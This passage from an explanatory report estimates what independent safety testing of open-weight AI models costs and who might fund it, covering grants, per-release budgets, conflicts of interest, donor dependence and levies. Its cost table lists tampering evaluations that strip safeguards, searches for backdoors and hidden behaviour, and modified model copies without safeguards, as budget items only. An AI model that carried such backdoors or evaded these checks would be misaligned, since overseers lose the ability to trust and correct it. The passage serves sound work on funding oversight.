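| Epoch AI, from Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | $22.7 million | Research on AI, including evaluation | Epoch AI |
| RAND and METR's Canary project | Undated | No sum given | Evaluation in general | RAND |
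| Mangal's safety index | July 2026 | $2,000 | Open-weight models | Manifund |

Only the $2,000 is reserved for open-weight models, but the general budgets also fund work on them. CAISI and UK AISI both tested Kimi K3, and part of the increase requested for CAISI would pay for analysing leading Chinese models. FAR.AI plans to spend some of its money on ways to verify developers' safety claims.

The rows can't be added into a meaningful total because some sums are yearly, others are single grants, and some of the Alignment Project's money may also appear in UK AISI's budget. The extra £120 million has no stated period. If the government spread it over three years, it would raise UK AISI's planned yearly budget by two-thirds.

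Grants from calls for proposals have also paid for tests that governments later used. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) *Request for Proposals* notes that two benchmarks from the funder's 2023 call helped the British and American institutes test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. This newer call, which closed in April 2025, sought harder tests of dangerous abilities, better evaluation science, and better access for outside testers, much of which open weights already provide.

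### What checks cost

Simple tests are cheap if the testers work for free. Mangal asked for $13,400 to test 10 to 15 models, or about $900 to $1,300 each. This included $8,000 for processors and $2,000 for models to grade the answers, but no salary. (The listed items actually add up to $14,300, because the total leaves out $900 for coffee and Red Bull.)

Expert-written questions cost more. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and Epoch AI received $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Benchmarks also need maintenance. Coefficient Giving awarded Epoch AI $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, but it still needed major corrections the following year.

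An agent may work for hours on a single task, using many tokens. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each, so five attempts at each of ten similar tasks might cost $50,000. Shorter tasks would cost much less.

Trials that measure how much a model helps people do a task cost even more. Paying 200 participants $50 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $200,000, and employing a researcher to run the trial for a year might cost another $250,000. A trial in a biology laboratory would also need equipment and safety staff.

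### A rough yearly budget

Testing every major open release thoroughly might cost about $4.3 million a year in staff time. RAND's review covered 37 model families released over 16 months, which is about 28 a year. This assumes that each release takes 31 weeks of staff time, which is a guess, and that a tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, or about $5,000 a week.

The tampering evaluation would use TamperBench's nine kinds of modification with 40 settings each, or 360 training runs. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $68 in computing. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 3.4 times as many parameters per token, so a similar run might cost about $230.

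| Check | Staff time | Other costs | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the developer's tests and standard safety tests | 4 weeks | $5,000 for computing and grading | $25,000 |
| Tampering evaluation | 8 weeks | 360 training runs at $230 each | $123,000 |
| Long agent tasks | 8 weeks | 50 attempts at $1,000 each | $90,000 |
| Search for backdoors and other hidden behaviour | 6 weeks | $5,000 for computing | $35,000 |
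| Specialist review of answers, and a public report | 5 weeks | None | $25,000 |
| Total | 31 weeks | $143,000 | $298,000 |

For 28 releases, this comes to $8.3 million a year. New private questions in five subjects, at $200,000 per subject, would add $1 million. Three human trials at $450,000 each would add $1.35 million. The total is about $10.7 million, and the work would require about 20 full-time staff.

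The estimate of $298,000 per release is close to the $300,000 minimum that Brundage and colleagues give for their cheapest kind of audit, although that audit also includes interviews and internal documents. At their maximum of $600,000 per release, the yearly total would be about $19 million. If only ten releases received every check and the other 18 received only the first, the yearly total would fall to about $6 million.

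Several things could raise the cost. Retraining a model as large as Kimi K2.5 takes far more memory than the calculation allows for. A second team might need to repeat the most important tests. The budget also leaves out modified copies. Casper counted roughly 7,000 copies without safeguards, and testing them all would cost about $6.3 million even at Mangal's lowest price of $900 each.

The $10.7 million is about as much as CAISI receives for all its work. It is also about 12% of the roughly $91 million combined yearly budget of CAISI and UK AISI, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. Neither institute's published budget shows what share goes to these tests. If the two institutes already spent 12% of their combined budget on them, this programme would have no gap. If they spent 5% and nobody else contributed, the gap would be about $6 million a year.

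Even the higher figure is small compared with what governments and donors already commit to AI safety, so routine testing of open models may depend more on funders' priorities than on how much money they have. But this budget covers only existing methods. Learning whether safety tests predict real harm, or building backdoor scanners that work on large models, would cost more, and nobody can say how much research either would take.

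### Why companies pay too little

Anyone can use a public test result, including people who paid nothing for it. Suppose a thorough test costs $300,000 and would be worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 companies that use the model. The test would be worth $1 million in total, but no single company has a reason to pay for it. If each company instead ran its own quick test for $900, they would spend $900,000 altogether and still lack the thorough one. Mangal argues that such duplication is already common, but gives no data on how often it happens.

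A developer that sells access to a model can charge more if customers trust the model. A developer that gives the weights away gains much less from that trust, because any company that hosts the model can use the same safety results to attract customers. It may still have some reason to pay for safety research. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its own hosted models, and Nvidia sells the processors that run open models.

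Developers offer outside researchers little money. Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, found that OpenAI and Anthropic typically offered about $1,000 in credits. It found no funding from DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), although all three had published the weights of their leading models. They may have supported researchers in ways the comparison missed. The OpenAI and Anthropic credits are of little use for testing open models because they pay for the companies' own services, not for running downloaded weights.

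Evaluators that depend on developers for income have a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that assessors may own shares in a former employer or hope to work for a company they are assessing.

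Epoch AI discloses that it has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies. It considers whether it will have full editorial control before it accepts a partner. It doesn't publish the sums it receives for most of this paid work, so outsiders can't judge how much it depends on any one company.

### Dependence on a few donors

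Philanthropy lets evaluators avoid taking money directly from developers but can make them dependent on one donor. Epoch AI lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, and about $48 million (96%) of that came from Coefficient Giving. The list leaves out small donations and income from paid work, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the unsigned newsletter itbb, argues that much of the field has the same problem. Its figure of $336 million for Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is unreliable, because elsewhere it gives the same figure for the funder's spending on all causes. The article also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, but it found no evidence that these ties had influenced any grants.

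It also reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. This matters because SaferAI compared the refusals of GLM-5.2, an open model, with those of Anthropic's Claude. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's safety rating three times, and CAISI separately found weak refusals in GLM-5.2, so there are good reasons to take SaferAI's result seriously.

A donor can influence research by choosing which projects to fund, even if it never interferes with the results. If one funder cares mainly about catastrophic risks, researchers who want to check how often transcription software invents medical treatments may have nowhere to apply. In its call, for example, Open Philanthropy accepted general work on evaluation science only if the results could transfer to abilities relevant to serious risks, and it required proposals for new benchmarks to have a link to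 a global catastrophe.

Pay is another difficulty. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more at a private company. Universities face the same competition, and when a senior academic leaves for a company, the university also loses someone who would have trained new evaluators. If staff cost twice as much as assumed, the yearly budget would rise from $10.7 million to nearly $16 million.

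### Ways to pay evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10–50 million per company, so one contribution could cover most or all of the testing budget above. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

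The randomised trial of environmental auditors supports paying assessors centrally. But companies could leave a voluntary fund if they disliked its findings. The largest contributors might also be companies whose closed models compete with open ones, and they could press the fund to ignore open releases or concentrate on their faults. Koivula and Tlaie's employers have an interest too. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, which could receive money for assessments.

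A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving, but governments would have to decide whom to charge. A fee of $298,000 per release might deter a university from publishing, and foreign developers could refuse to pay. Charging companies that host models would raise money from foreign models too, but not from people who run the weights on their own machines.

Public institutes could pay for tests whether or not developers cooperate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year but said CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. A later House bill he co-wrote proposed $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), but Congress had not passed it by November 2026. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer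 Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

More money seems to help. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for several recent models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. But the companies choose what to list, so this is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work.

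Politicians can also restrict a public institute. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the restriction either ended quickly or did not cover everything. In its budget request, NIST also says that a larger CAISI would promote "global adoption of American AI". That aim gives CAISI a reason to emphasise the faults of Chinese models, so outsiders need to be able to repeat its tests.

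Shared public computing would help outside testers. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes a planned twentyfold expansion of the UK's AI Research Resource, which provides computing power for AI research. But testers would have to compete with other researchers for time on it. Free computing would also save at most about $4 million of the $10.7 million budget, and most of the rest pays for people.

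Bounties pay only people who find a flaw, so a funder spends little if nobody finds one, and the testers bear the financial risk. If a week's work costs a tester $5,000 and has a 5% chance of winning a $10,000 bounty, the expected payment is only $500. Most people would try only quick attacks, and the funder might never learn how many attempts failed. Bounties for open models would work best before release.
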